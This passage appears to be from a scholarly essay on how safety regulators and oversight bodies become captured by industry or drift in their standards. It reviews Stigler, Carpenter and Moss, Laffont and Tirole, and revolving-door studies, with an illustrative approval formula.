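# Capture and drift of bodies appointed as safety guardians

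## What it means for a safety guardian to be captured or to drift

Governments and companies often hand decisions about safety to a separate body. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, mine inspectors decide whether a shaft is fit to work in, and a committee of a company's board may make the final decision on whether a product is ready for release. A safety guardian is any person or body that holds authority over a safety decision because others expect it to be independent or cautious. A guardian is captured when the industry it oversees causes a lasting shift in its decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Drift is a broader term for any gradual change in a guardian's standards, intended or not. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about capture, mostly of government agencies, and still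 disagree about how common it is and what would prove it.

### Why the decision goes to someone more cautious

A safety guardian should be independent because a firm that profits from a launch is a poor judge of whether the launch is safe. It is less obvious why a society would choose a guardian more cautious than itself, since that means delegating to a body whose values differ from its own.

The best-known answer comes from monetary policy. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than the society does. A government that sets policy afresh each year is tempted to let prices rise a little to gain some jobs. Workers and firms foresee this and build it into wages, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. A banker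 who dislikes inflation more resists the temptation, and workers and firms expect this too. The drawback is that when a large shock hits supply, the same banker lets employment swing more than the public would choose. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

Safety decisions look similar, though this is only an analogy to Rogoff's result. A company may sincerely promise to hold back dangerous products. But on each launch day the benefits are near, the harm is only possible, and one more exception seems reasonable. A guardian who counts harm more heavily than the company does can keep the promise on the company's behalf. A guardian's caution weight is how heavily it counts expected harm against expected benefit. A weight of 1 is neutral, and higher weights are more cautious. The weight must be finite here too, since a guardian with an infinite weight would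 never approve anything that carried any risk.

A strict target is an alternative to appointing someone with a cautious temperament. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* presents a model in which a central bank with ordinary preferences and a deliberately low inflation target does better than Rogoff's conservative banker, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. The safety counterpart would be a written ceiling on acceptable risk that people of ordinary caution apply. Such a ceiling helps against drift because outsiders can see when somebody changes it.

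### Capture, strong, weak and corrosive

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the definition that much recent work starts from. It defines capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One bad decision does not qualify, and a rule that benefits firms is not enough either, because the benefit may come from a mistake, a coincidence or an overlap between the firms' interests and the public's. The definition does not specify a mechanism. Bribes, threats of litigation and a shared outlook can all count, and the guardian need not be aware that it has been captured. The definition also applies to a committee inside a company if "the industry" is replaced with "the executive".

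Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence makes regulation less beneficial but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. It is strong when the damage is so great that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, subtract a regulation's costs and the loss due to capture from its benefits, and call capture weak if the remainder clears some cutoff and strong if it does not. For example, if the benefits are 100, the costs 60 and the cutoff zero, a loss of 15 leaves 25 and capture is weak, while a loss of 50 leaves minus 10 and capture is strong.

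A regulator that gives in to industry on almost every decision can still be only weakly captured, if its remaining work prevents enough harm, while slight industry influence can tip a regulation that was barely worth having into strong capture. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter used the terms differently, reserving "strong" for cases where industry in effect crafts and implements the policy and giving the FDA's regulation of medical devices as a weak case. The two scales will usually agree, but they measure different things, and only net benefit bears on whether an agency is worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

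Older theorists, above all the Chicago economist George Stigler, thought of capture as established firms using regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation less strict than the law intended or than the public interest would recommend. Firms can weaken a rule's wording, application or enforcement. As a plausible example, Carpenter and Moss cite two federal banking regulators that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. They think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than the older kind. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts that this shift has happened, but he suggests retiring the word "capture" altogether rather than extending it.

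Corrosive capture is the main worry for safety guardians because the harm comes from approvals that should have been refused and inspections that never took place. Stigler's followers could answer capture with deregulation, but abolishing a corroded safety regulator would give the firms what they wanted. Strong corrosive capture therefore calls for replacing the regulator.

### What would prove it

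In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who was about to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older such a commission gets, he wrote, the more inclined it will be to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only an interested party's prediction and does not show what the commission went on to do.

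They ask for three things from anyone who claims capture:

- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that is specific enough for others to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first item is harder than it looks. Some would measure the public interest by what elected majorities repeatedly choose, others by welfare economics calculations. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested a workable substitute, the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. A company's committee has no such statute, but a charter or published safety policy could be used instead. Most claims fail on the third item, because neither motive nor a correlation between what firms wanted and what they got is enough.

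The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting illustrates the test. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises what David Moss and Jonathan Decker found when they re-examined the record. Radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies. Broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Later writers had treated the decision as a classic case of capture in which incumbent stations shut out rivals.

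Wallach complains that hardly any case could pass such a test without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to US air routes until its abolition, comes closest, but even there they call part of the proof elusive. Wallach also notes how hard it is to tell capture from a business winning an argument on the merits. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but defend it because they think over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. Their standard seems right for judging past cases. The consequences of error are different for someone designing a safety committee, because proof of intent tends to come after the accident, if at all. A plausible route to capture is therefore enough reason to add a safeguard against it.

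### Rival explanations

Several other things can make a guardian look captured. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that few studies have ruled them out.

The dullest is lack of money. A guardian with too few inspectors will let through what a better-staffed one would have stopped, and nobody need have leaned on it. (If the industry lobbied for the small budget, the charge of capture returns, but the captured body is then the legislature.)

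An agency may also go easy on industry because its political leaders want it to. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied the US Mine Safety and Health Administration and found that political appointees measurably affected its actions, beyond the industry's influence. They call it "conditional forbearance" when voters elect a business-friendly government and the agency follows. According to Wallach, the difference matters because more upright regulators could prevent accidents at a captured agency, but new staff would change little at one that is following its political leaders and balancing aims whose weights change with an election or a disaster. The same uncertainty applies to the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator at the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill. According to *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), most observers asked why it was captured and few asked how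 far.

Officials may also simply believe in light regulation. The legal scholar James Kwak, who developed the idea that regulators can absorb an industry's outlook through social contact, admitted that the hard part was telling such influence apart from "plain old ideology" (Kwak, in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*). Carpenter and Moss would distinguish the two by asking whether firms deliberately shaped the climate of opinion for private benefit. That test is clear in principle but hard to apply, because firms fund research and argue their case all the time, and tracing one official's convictions to those efforts is nearly impossible.

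Honest learning is the most instructive alternative to capture as an explanation for why a regulator treats some firms better than others. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modeled a drug regulator over which producers have no political influence. The regulator watches evidence of harm build up over time as X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the noise in the trials and z(t) is a random term. Because approval is hard to reverse, the regulator approves a drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting for more data. Large, established firms still win approval sooner, even when their safety records are worse than average, because the regulator knows them better from past applications and has less left to learn. The regulator also approves the first drug for a disease faster than later,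 better ones, because patients with no treatment press hard for it. The approval times alone would therefore show the pattern that Stigler's followers take as a sign of capture.

### Drift towards too much caution

Guardians can also become too strict. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that labour unions or activists may capture a regulation, since such groups can value safety or the environment more than the public does. Fear of blame can have a similar effect without pressure from any group. People harmed by a bad approval can be identified and have lawyers, whereas people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared seldom know it. A guardian that protects its reputation will therefore lean towards refusal where harm is visible, and towards approval where the people waiting for a product are organised. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that reputation explains the FDA's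 record better than either "capture" or "overreach". The industry opposed many of the agency's growing powers, which counts against capture, and the agency has been flexible on drugs for HIV and cancer, which counts against overreach.

### A decision rule

A small formula helps to keep these possibilities apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an empirical model of any agency. Suppose that a guardian approves a product when

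B − w·p·H + t > 0

Here B is the benefit of approval, H the size of the possible harm, p the guardian's estimate of its probability, w the guardian's caution weight, and t the guardian's private gain from approving. Suppose B is 100, H is 10,000, p is 0.8% and t is zero, so the expected harm is 80. A neutral guardian (w = 1) calculates a net benefit of 20 and approves. A cautious guardian (w = 2) counts the harm as 160, calculates a net benefit of −60 and blocks.

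The cautious guardian is acting reasonably, because the people who supplied the 0.8% estimate may have been too optimistic. If the true probability is 1.6%, even a neutral judge who knew it would block the product. Doubling the weight is a crude protection against that error, but if 0.8% was right, it deprives the public of a product worth 20 on balance.

Four changes turn the cautious guardian's refusal into an approval:

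| What changes | At the start | The verdict flips when |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain (t) | 0 | it exceeds 60 |
| Caution weight (w) | 2 | it falls below 1.25 |
| Estimated probability of harm (p) | 0.8% | it falls below 0.5% |
| Who holds the seat | a cautious person | a neutral person takes over |

Economic capture acts on t through material rewards or political support. Cognitive capture acts on p, because a guardian that relies on the industry's data, models and experts may sincerely come to believe that the risk is 0.4%. Cultural capture acts mainly on w, through shared identity, deference to status and personal relationships. The change in the last row can happen when one person leaves and another is appointed, without anyone changing their mind. Habit can also wear down the people who stay, as in Marver Bernstein's account of agencies that lose their zeal with age.

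Each row can also have an innocent explanation. New evidence may have lowered p to 0.4%, or an elected government may have exercised its right to choose a less cautious appointee. The value of t can also be negative. A neutral guardian that expects to suffer 25 in blame for approving a product will refuse one it ought to allow.

The changes can also alter the verdict together when none would alone. If w falls from 2 to 1.6, p falls from 0.8% to 0.7%, and t rises from zero to 15, the total is 100 − 112 + 15 = 3, and the guardian approves. An investigator who examined the change of attitude, the estimate and the private gain separately would clear the guardian on each.

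## Economic capture, from Stigler to models of collusion

Economic capture acts on t, the guardian's private gain from approving. Most economists who worked on it studied regulators that set prices or issued licences in industries such as trucking, airlines and electricity. They asked who has a reason to reward a regulator, how much the regulator's compliance is worth, and what the public would have to spend to prevent the deal.

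### What an industry wants, and what it offers in return

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, started from the one resource that a government has and the largest firm lacks, the power to coerce. An industry can turn that power to its own profit in four ways:

- a direct subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in air mail payments that US domestic airlines had received by 1968;
- control over the entry of rivals, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board let no new trunk airline start in the three decades after its creation in 1938;
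- measures against substitutes and in favour of complements (butter producers would like less margarine and more bread);
- price-fixing, backed by a body that can punish firms for undercutting.

Stigler argued that an industry able to choose among these will usually prefer a barrier to entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy draws in new firms that then share it. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if the existing refiners had not had to share it with every newcomer.

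Political parties sell these favours in return for votes and resources. An industry can supply campaign contributions, executives to run fund-raising, jobs for party workers, and publicity to rally supporters and weaken the opposition. Stigler suspected that legislators' law practices were a common channel for payment. Everyone employs lawyers, so a firm can send business to a congressman's practice without attracting attention, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician.

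Stigler argued that voters do not stop such favours, even though they outnumber any industry and lose more than it gains, because finding out about them is not worth each voter's effort. Unlike a traveller, who chooses between train and plane on each trip and bears the result, a voter chooses a representative every few years, on a bundle of issues that mostly do not concern him. The oil quota cost roughly 200 million Americans about $25 each. If a hundred firms (an invented number) had shared the $2.5 billion benefit equally, each would have had $25 million at stake. A representative who turns down ten large industries will face ten efforts to elect someone more obliging, and the people who lose a little from each favour do not form a lasting coalition.

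Small groups also find it easier to act together. Each member would like the others to pay for the lobbying, since a favourable rule also benefits those who paid nothing. The economist Mancur Olson described this free-rider problem in 1965. It is worst in large groups where each member has little to gain, and mildest among a few firms that can watch each other and might each gain enough to pay alone. Stigler built on Olson's work but conceded that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He suggested only as a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more money into a campaign.

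Stigler concluded from this that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads, which he thought was like denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He saw no use in preaching to the commissioners. He argued that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers.

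### Two weak tests

Stigler tested the theory on truck regulation and occupational licensing. By the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, every state limited their size and weight. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were too long for trucks to compete well, and where better roads could bear the load. He regressed each state's weight limit on trucks per thousand of farm population, average length of rail haul, and the share of highways with a high-grade surface. All three variables were statistically significant in the expected direction. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

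The licensing results were much poorer. Stigler looked at when each state first licensed each of a set of occupations. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was larger and where more of its members lived in big cities, which would make it easier for them to organise. More than half of the coefficients were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, size had no detectable effect, but city living did. The estimate implies that an entirely urban occupation would have been licensed about 12 years before an entirely rural one. The data were also crude. For barbers, he used figures from 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

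A rival explanation weakens Stigler's evidence more than the crudeness of his data does. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, cite Carpenter's point that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people in such states, so a state acting only in the public interest would also have set looser weight limits. Licensing may likewise have come first to the places where most people used the service and needed protection from bad practitioners.

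The trucking limits also hurt truckers, the industry being regulated. Railroads and farmers shaped the rule, so the result supports the broad claim that organised interests influence regulation, but not the narrower claim that an industry acquires its own regulator. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

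### Why the industry rarely gets everything

The economist Sam Peltzman put Stigler's argument into mathematical form in 1976 and changed its prediction. In his model, as Carrigan and Coglianese summarise it, both consumers and the industry make demands on the regulator, and a rational regulator chooses the outcome that brings the most political support overall.

An invented example shows why this leaves the industry short of its ideal. Suppose that a monopolist has no costs and sells 10 − p units at a price of p. Its profit is p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. The consumers' surplus, meaning what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is (10 − p)²/2, or 12.5 at that price. Let the regulator count a unit of consumer surplus at one third of a unit of profit, because consumers reward it less. It then maximises

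p(10 − p) + (1/3)·(10 − p)²/2

and sets the price at 4. The industry loses 1 and consumers gain 5.5.

Near the price that maximises the industry's profit, a small cut hardly changes profit but saves buyers a good deal. A regulator with any reason to please consumers will therefore make some concession to them, but the industry in the example still keeps 96% of its maximum profit. So a guardian's refusal to give the industry something reveals rather little about whether the industry has captured it. The size of the refusal relative to what was at stake is more informative.

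### A supervisor who can hide evidence but not forge it

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the officials who work under them, so his theory cannot explain why a legislature that wants honest regulation might fail to get it. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991), Laffont and Tirole used a three-level model to study this. Congress, at the top, represents the public. They assume it is benevolent, which they acknowledge is an oversimplification. A supervising agency and a regulated firm are below Congress.

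The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress sees the total cost but cannot tell whether a high figure reflects poor technology or lack of effort. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, make less effort and collect payments meant for a firm with higher costs. The firm's gain from doing this is its rent, R. More generally, a rent is the gain a firm makes when information unfavourable to it stays hidden or a rule is bent in its favour.

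The supervisor investigates whether the firm is efficient. With some probability it obtains proof either way, and otherwise it learns nothing. It can conceal proof and claim to have found nothing, but it cannot fabricate proof. Proof that the firm is inefficient would not reduce the firm's rent, so the firm will pay to suppress only proof that it is efficient.

The firm will pay at most R for the supervisor's silence, but some of that is lost before it reaches the supervisor. Passing 1 unit of value to the supervisor costs the firm 1 + k, where k covers the risk of prosecution, the waste in giving dinners instead of cash, the supervisor's discomfort at betraying the public, and the cost of organising. The supervisor can therefore receive at most R/(1 + k). If R is 30 million and k is 0.5, that is 30/1.5 = 20 million.

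Congress can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least 20 million more for disclosing the evidence than for reporting that it found nothing. A flat salary would be enough if nobody could influence the supervisor, but here it would let the firm outbid the public. Most of the reward is a transfer from taxpayers to an official whose welfare also counts in the model. The loss comes from the taxes that finance it. Laffont and Tirole put that loss at around 0.3 per dollar raised in the United States, or 6 million on a reward of 20 million. Leaving the firm its rent of 30 million would lose 9 million by the same calculation.

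The other remedy is to shrink R. If R falls to 15 million, a reward of 10 million is enough. Congress does this by moving towards cost-plus contracts, which reimburse more of whatever the firm spends and reward it less for economising. An efficient firm then gains less by posing as inefficient. But a firm with poor technology makes less effort to cut costs, so output falls and the price rises. In the model's solution, Congress uses both remedies, rewarding disclosure and reducing R. Tougher bribery laws would also help, since raising k from 0.5 to 2 lowers the value of silence to 10 million.

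No bribes are paid in this solution, because Congress already offers the agency as much as a bribe would. Laffont and Tirole compare actual collusion to the tip of an iceberg, whose hidden part is the rules and weakened incentives that exist to prevent collusion. The threat of capture may therefore harm the public even when an agency has a spotless record, by requiring rules that would be unnecessary if nobody could tempt the agency's staff.

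The model also has the unexpected result that opposing lobbies can reinforce each other, because a group's power depends partly on whether it gains when Congress is poorly informed. Suppose that local residents suffer from pollution that rises with the firm's output. Poorly informed regulation lowers output, so the residents also gain when the supervisor withholds evidence, and the better they organise, the larger the firm's rent becomes. If the firm can instead install equipment that reduces pollution at a given output, the residents want Congress to be well informed and have no reason to buy the supervisor's silence.

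These results assume that the supervisor can show others any evidence it finds. Laffont and Tirole also modeled a firm with "soft" information, which it can assert but not prove. They found that Congress sometimes does better by letting one group of customers pay the firm to tell the truth, to offset another group that would pay it to lie.

### Dealing with the same firm year after year

No court will enforce a bargain to stay silent, so the firm can accept the silence and then refuse to pay. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, models capture as the product of repeated interaction between an interest group and an agency, and this repetition takes the place of court enforcement. He finds that the long-run outcome depends on how patient the legislature, the regulator and the firm are and on what each of them knows. He also links the cost of side deals, the k above,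 to how institutions are set up.

A calculation much simpler than Martimort's model shows why repetition matters. Suppose that the 30 million rent recurs every year, that the supervisor stays silent first and the firm pays afterwards, and that the supervisor will disclose everything in future if the firm ever fails to pay. Let δ be the value today of 1 unit next year. A firm that spends x on the reward each year saves x by cheating now and loses 30 − x in every later year. It keeps its promise only if

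x ≤ δ/(1 − δ) · (30 − x), which simplifies to x ≤ 30δ.

In a single encounter δ is zero, and the firm can make no believable promise. With δ at 0.9 it can credibly promise to spend 27 million, of which 18 million reaches the supervisor when k is 0.5. If the supervisor has an even chance of moving to other work by next year, δ in effect halves to 0.45 and the supervisor can count on only 9 million. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a reputation for hiring lenient officials can also make a firm's promise of a future job believable.

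Familiarity may also lower k. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the two sides learn whom they can trust, silence on the same rent is worth 25 million. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress responds to a lower k by shrinking the stakes further. If the relationship grows closer with time, the equivalent is to gradually replace the agency's judgement with fixed rules as it ages, so that officials have less to sell. This mechanism differs from Bernstein's account of lost zeal because the deals on offer can improve while an official's attitude stays the same.

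Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003), in *Regulatory Inertia*, find that freeing a regulator from political control gives it more room to collude with interest groups, to the disadvantage of the politicians now in office. Independence also makes it harder for later governments with different preferences to change policy. A government that appoints an independent guardian to preserve its own cautious policy therefore accepts a greater risk of collusion in exchange for that stability.

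### How the theory has fared

Evidence against Stigler's boldest claim soon emerged. In the 1970s Congress passed consumer and environmental laws that industry opposed. Later in the decade and in the early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, although Stigler's theory implied that firms in those industries would defend their barriers to entry. Carrigan and Coglianese conclude that there is no iron law of business control, since firms keep fighting costly rules and often lose. They add that Stigler did not quite claim such a law. He wrote in the same article that a large industry cannot always get what it wants. They also mention the objection that a theory built only on self-interest leaves out officials who join an agency because they believe in its mission.

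Peltzman returned to the question in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. He now separates the creation of a regulator from its operation. He thinks the theory explains creation badly. Firms resisted the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour reforms of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, and economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins or ends. But once an agency exists, the regulated firms adapt to it and usually play a prominent part in what it does. Other interests can compete with them if they organise as well.

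Peltzman illustrates the first half of this from his own experience. In 1970 and 1971 he worked on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, on a plan to bring more competition to railroads and trucking. The truckers and the Teamsters union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain, hardly lobbied. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, ended the plan when he summoned the officials to the White House and told them that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts. A few years later Ford was president, inflation was rising, and the government was paying billions to keep bankrupt railroads running. He ordered the same reform, and within five years Congress had enacted everything in the 1971 plan. Peltzman explains that the status quo is hard to change until it becomes politically unsustainable, and that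 the industry's wishes do not decide when that happens.

The anecdote comes from a participant and is weak evidence on its own, but his distinction fits the historical record better than Stigler's original claim. Legislatures often create safety bodies after an accident and over the industry's objections. On Peltzman's account, those objections are poor evidence that the agency will be independent of the industry ten years later, when the firms are still paying specialists to deal with it and most voters have stopped following its work.

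### What carries over to a body that sets no prices

A safety guardian does not set prices and usually has no subsidies to distribute, but it can control entry, another of the four things on Stigler's list. A demanding approval process can suit established firms that have already passed it or can more easily afford it, and critics of AI regulation make this objection today. But an industry more often wants fewer refusals and less delay from a safety body, which Stigler did not list.

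His argument about organisation applies especially strongly here. Suppose a product exposes each of ten million users to an extra one-in-a-million risk of death. About ten will die, but nobody knows which ten, and no single user has much reason to read the test reports. The manufacturer may stand to lose the whole value of the product. Victims and their families organise after an accident, too late to prevent the harm that followed from the approval.

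The model of collusion also applies to safety guardians, with some changes. The hidden fact is how dangerous the product is, and R is what the firm gains if evidence of danger never reaches the people who decide, such as earlier sales or avoiding a redesign. Leaving a failed test out of a report is easier than inventing one, so the assumption that supervisors hide evidence but do not forge it seems reasonable for test results. The assumption fits less well where the guardian offers a judgement that nobody else can check.

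In the earlier decision rule, the cautious guardian switched to approval once its private gain passed 60. With k at 0.5, the firm must give up 90 to deliver a gain of 60, so it will try only if approval is worth more than 90 to it. The gain need not be cash. Laffont and Tirole list other means of influence that apply equally well to a safety body, including personal relationships, pressure through elected officials with influence over the agency, and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. Inside a company, the executive may control a committee's budget and its members' reappointment.

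One of their results reverses in safety regulation. If Congress can shut down an inefficient firm, an efficient firm has nothing to gain by posing as inefficient, and the rent disappears. But a firm facing a safety regulator wants to pass as safe, and the regulator's power to refuse approval makes hiding the evidence profitable. The harsher the consequence of a bad finding, the more the firm will pay to suppress it, so it will pay far less to hide a fault that leads to a two-week repair than one that ends the product.

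Rewards for disclosure also need more care. A safety inspector on a flat salary has no financial reason to report an awkward finding, and Laffont and Tirole's model implies that somebody should provide one, through pay, promotion or protection from retaliation. But a bonus for every fault found may encourage inspectors to exaggerate faults that depend on judgement. Having two bodies search independently also makes it more expensive for the firm to keep a finding quiet, since it must then satisfy both.

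The remaining remedy is to give the guardian less to decide. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, a companion paper on regulatory institutions, argue that restricting an official's instruments or scope changes the official's incentive to side with interest groups. For a safety body, one such restriction would be a fixed limit on acceptable risk. This leaves a lenient official less to offer the firm, but it also prevents a conscientious one from blocking a product that meets the limit yet is dangerous for a reason the limit's drafters did not foresee.

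## What the revolving door does to regulators' decisions

Critics use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people between an overseeing body and the firms it oversees, and many regard it as a main route to capture. A future job is the reward that investigators are least likely to detect. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can report, but De Chiara and Schwarz point out that a firm and an official can trade leniency for a job without one, because both can see how the industry has treated earlier officials. Defenders of the revolving door say it brings able people into government. Researchers have tested both claims by tracing officials' careers and comparing the decisions of those who left for industry with those of officials who stayed.

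### Why a job prospect could push either way

An official who hopes to work in industry may go easy on the firms that could hire her. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call this the rent-seeking hypothesis. It is most plausible where firms want former officials for their contacts and their influence over old colleagues. If firms instead want people who understand complicated rules, an ambitious official has reason to master the rules and enforce them hard to show employers her skill. deHaan and colleagues call this the human capital hypothesis.

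Both hypotheses concern t, the guardian's private gain from approving in the earlier decision rule. A job that rewards favours makes t positive, and a job that rewards a reputation for rigour makes it negative. A negative t can harm the public in the same way as fear of blame, by leading her to refuse a product worth having. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a related danger, that officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to favour complicated ones.

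A recruit from industry may bring its outlook along with its expertise. An official who wants to move to industry has a reason to make decisions that will please or impress a future employer. After she leaves, she can use her contacts and inside knowledge for a client, which affects her former colleagues' decisions. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* distinguishes the leniency that critics suspect before a move from the use of inside knowledge after it. An agency could have either problem without the other.

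### Leniency towards a future employer

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. It is not a safety body, but its examiners make a very large number of similar decisions, mostly alone, and the office records who made each one. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. Nearly all the examiners who left joined law firms that file applications for inventors. The cover sheet of the correspondence shows the law firm's name next to the examiner's but has no space for the inventor's company. Supervisors must approve a junior examiner's work but have little time to check it. After two years an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn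 as much as $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann write the protection that examiner i gives to firm j as

y = θx + η + ε

where x is how much the examiner wants to work at the firm, and η and ε together are what the examiner thinks the application deserves. Capture means that θ is above zero, so that wanting the job leads to better treatment. The difficulty is that η may rise with x for innocent reasons. An examiner who sees a series of excellent applications from one firm may approve them on their merits and also come to want a job there.

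They therefore compared each examiner's treatment of the future employer with the same examiner's treatment of other firms, while allowing for the fact that some firms file better applications than others. Examiners granted between 8.5 and 11.9 more patents per hundred applications to the firm that later hired them, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so the examiners could not have produced this result by picking out the easy ones. Four further tests make an innocent explanation harder to sustain:

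- The gap averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when firms were hiring more.
- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, by 4 to 7 percentage points. These are firms that they might have joined but did not.
- Examiners tended to take jobs near the place where they had studied, and those who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near there. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
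- Patents that went to a future employer later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, a common measure of quality.

The citations are the most important evidence. If examiners favoured a firm because its inventions were better, its patents should have attracted at least as many citations as others, but they attracted fewer. The patents were also broader. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualification to the shortest independent claim, which tends to define a patent's widest reach. Examiners added 11 to 14 fewer words to the claims of firms that later hired them.

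The weakest assumption is that no private match between an examiner and a firm, such as the examiner finding that firm's style of argument unusually persuasive, explains both the approvals and the job. The tests make such a match unlikely as a full explanation, though they cannot exclude it in every case. The tests also do not show that anyone struck a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely, and an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that the examiners who left had done better work on their other patents, which received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. An agency that stopped them from leaving might have failed to recruit some of its better staff.

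Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but like regulators, they judge firms that might hire their staff. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies covering the same firms, and tracked how the difference changed as the job move approached. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms they rated. The effect was modest, which Tabakovic and Wollmann put at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

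This comparison assumes that the benchmark agencies' ratings match what an analyst with no job in view would have given. If the departing analyst knew something good about the company that the other agencies had missed, an honest rating would look inflated. Cornaggia and colleagues checked the ratings against market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality and found that the inflated ratings had become less informative, which is evidence against the idea that the departing analysts knew more.

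Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found nearly the reverse among analysts who rated securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans). Investment banks that underwrote such bonds were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chance of a bank job rose. Both results can be true, because a bank may value accuracy in general and still welcome a generous rating on its own bonds. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that an earlier version of Kempf's work found both patterns in one group of analysts, who favoured their later employers but were more accurate overall. An average across all of an official's decisions can therefore hide leniency in the few that matter to one firm.

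*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites a study of approvals closer to safety regulation. In that study, Katic and Kim (2024) found that firms that appointed former officials of the US Department of Agriculture had received faster regulatory approval before the appointments. The faster approval would amount to leniency only if the products also turned out worse, as the patents did, since an official who knows a competent applicant well may need less time to decide.

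### Strictness from lawyers and bank supervisors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets, and its lawyers often leave for firms that defend clients against it. deHaan and colleagues tracked 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had moved to private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers measured how tough the lawyers' enforcement was by the damages collected, whether the Department of Justice brought criminal proceedings alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

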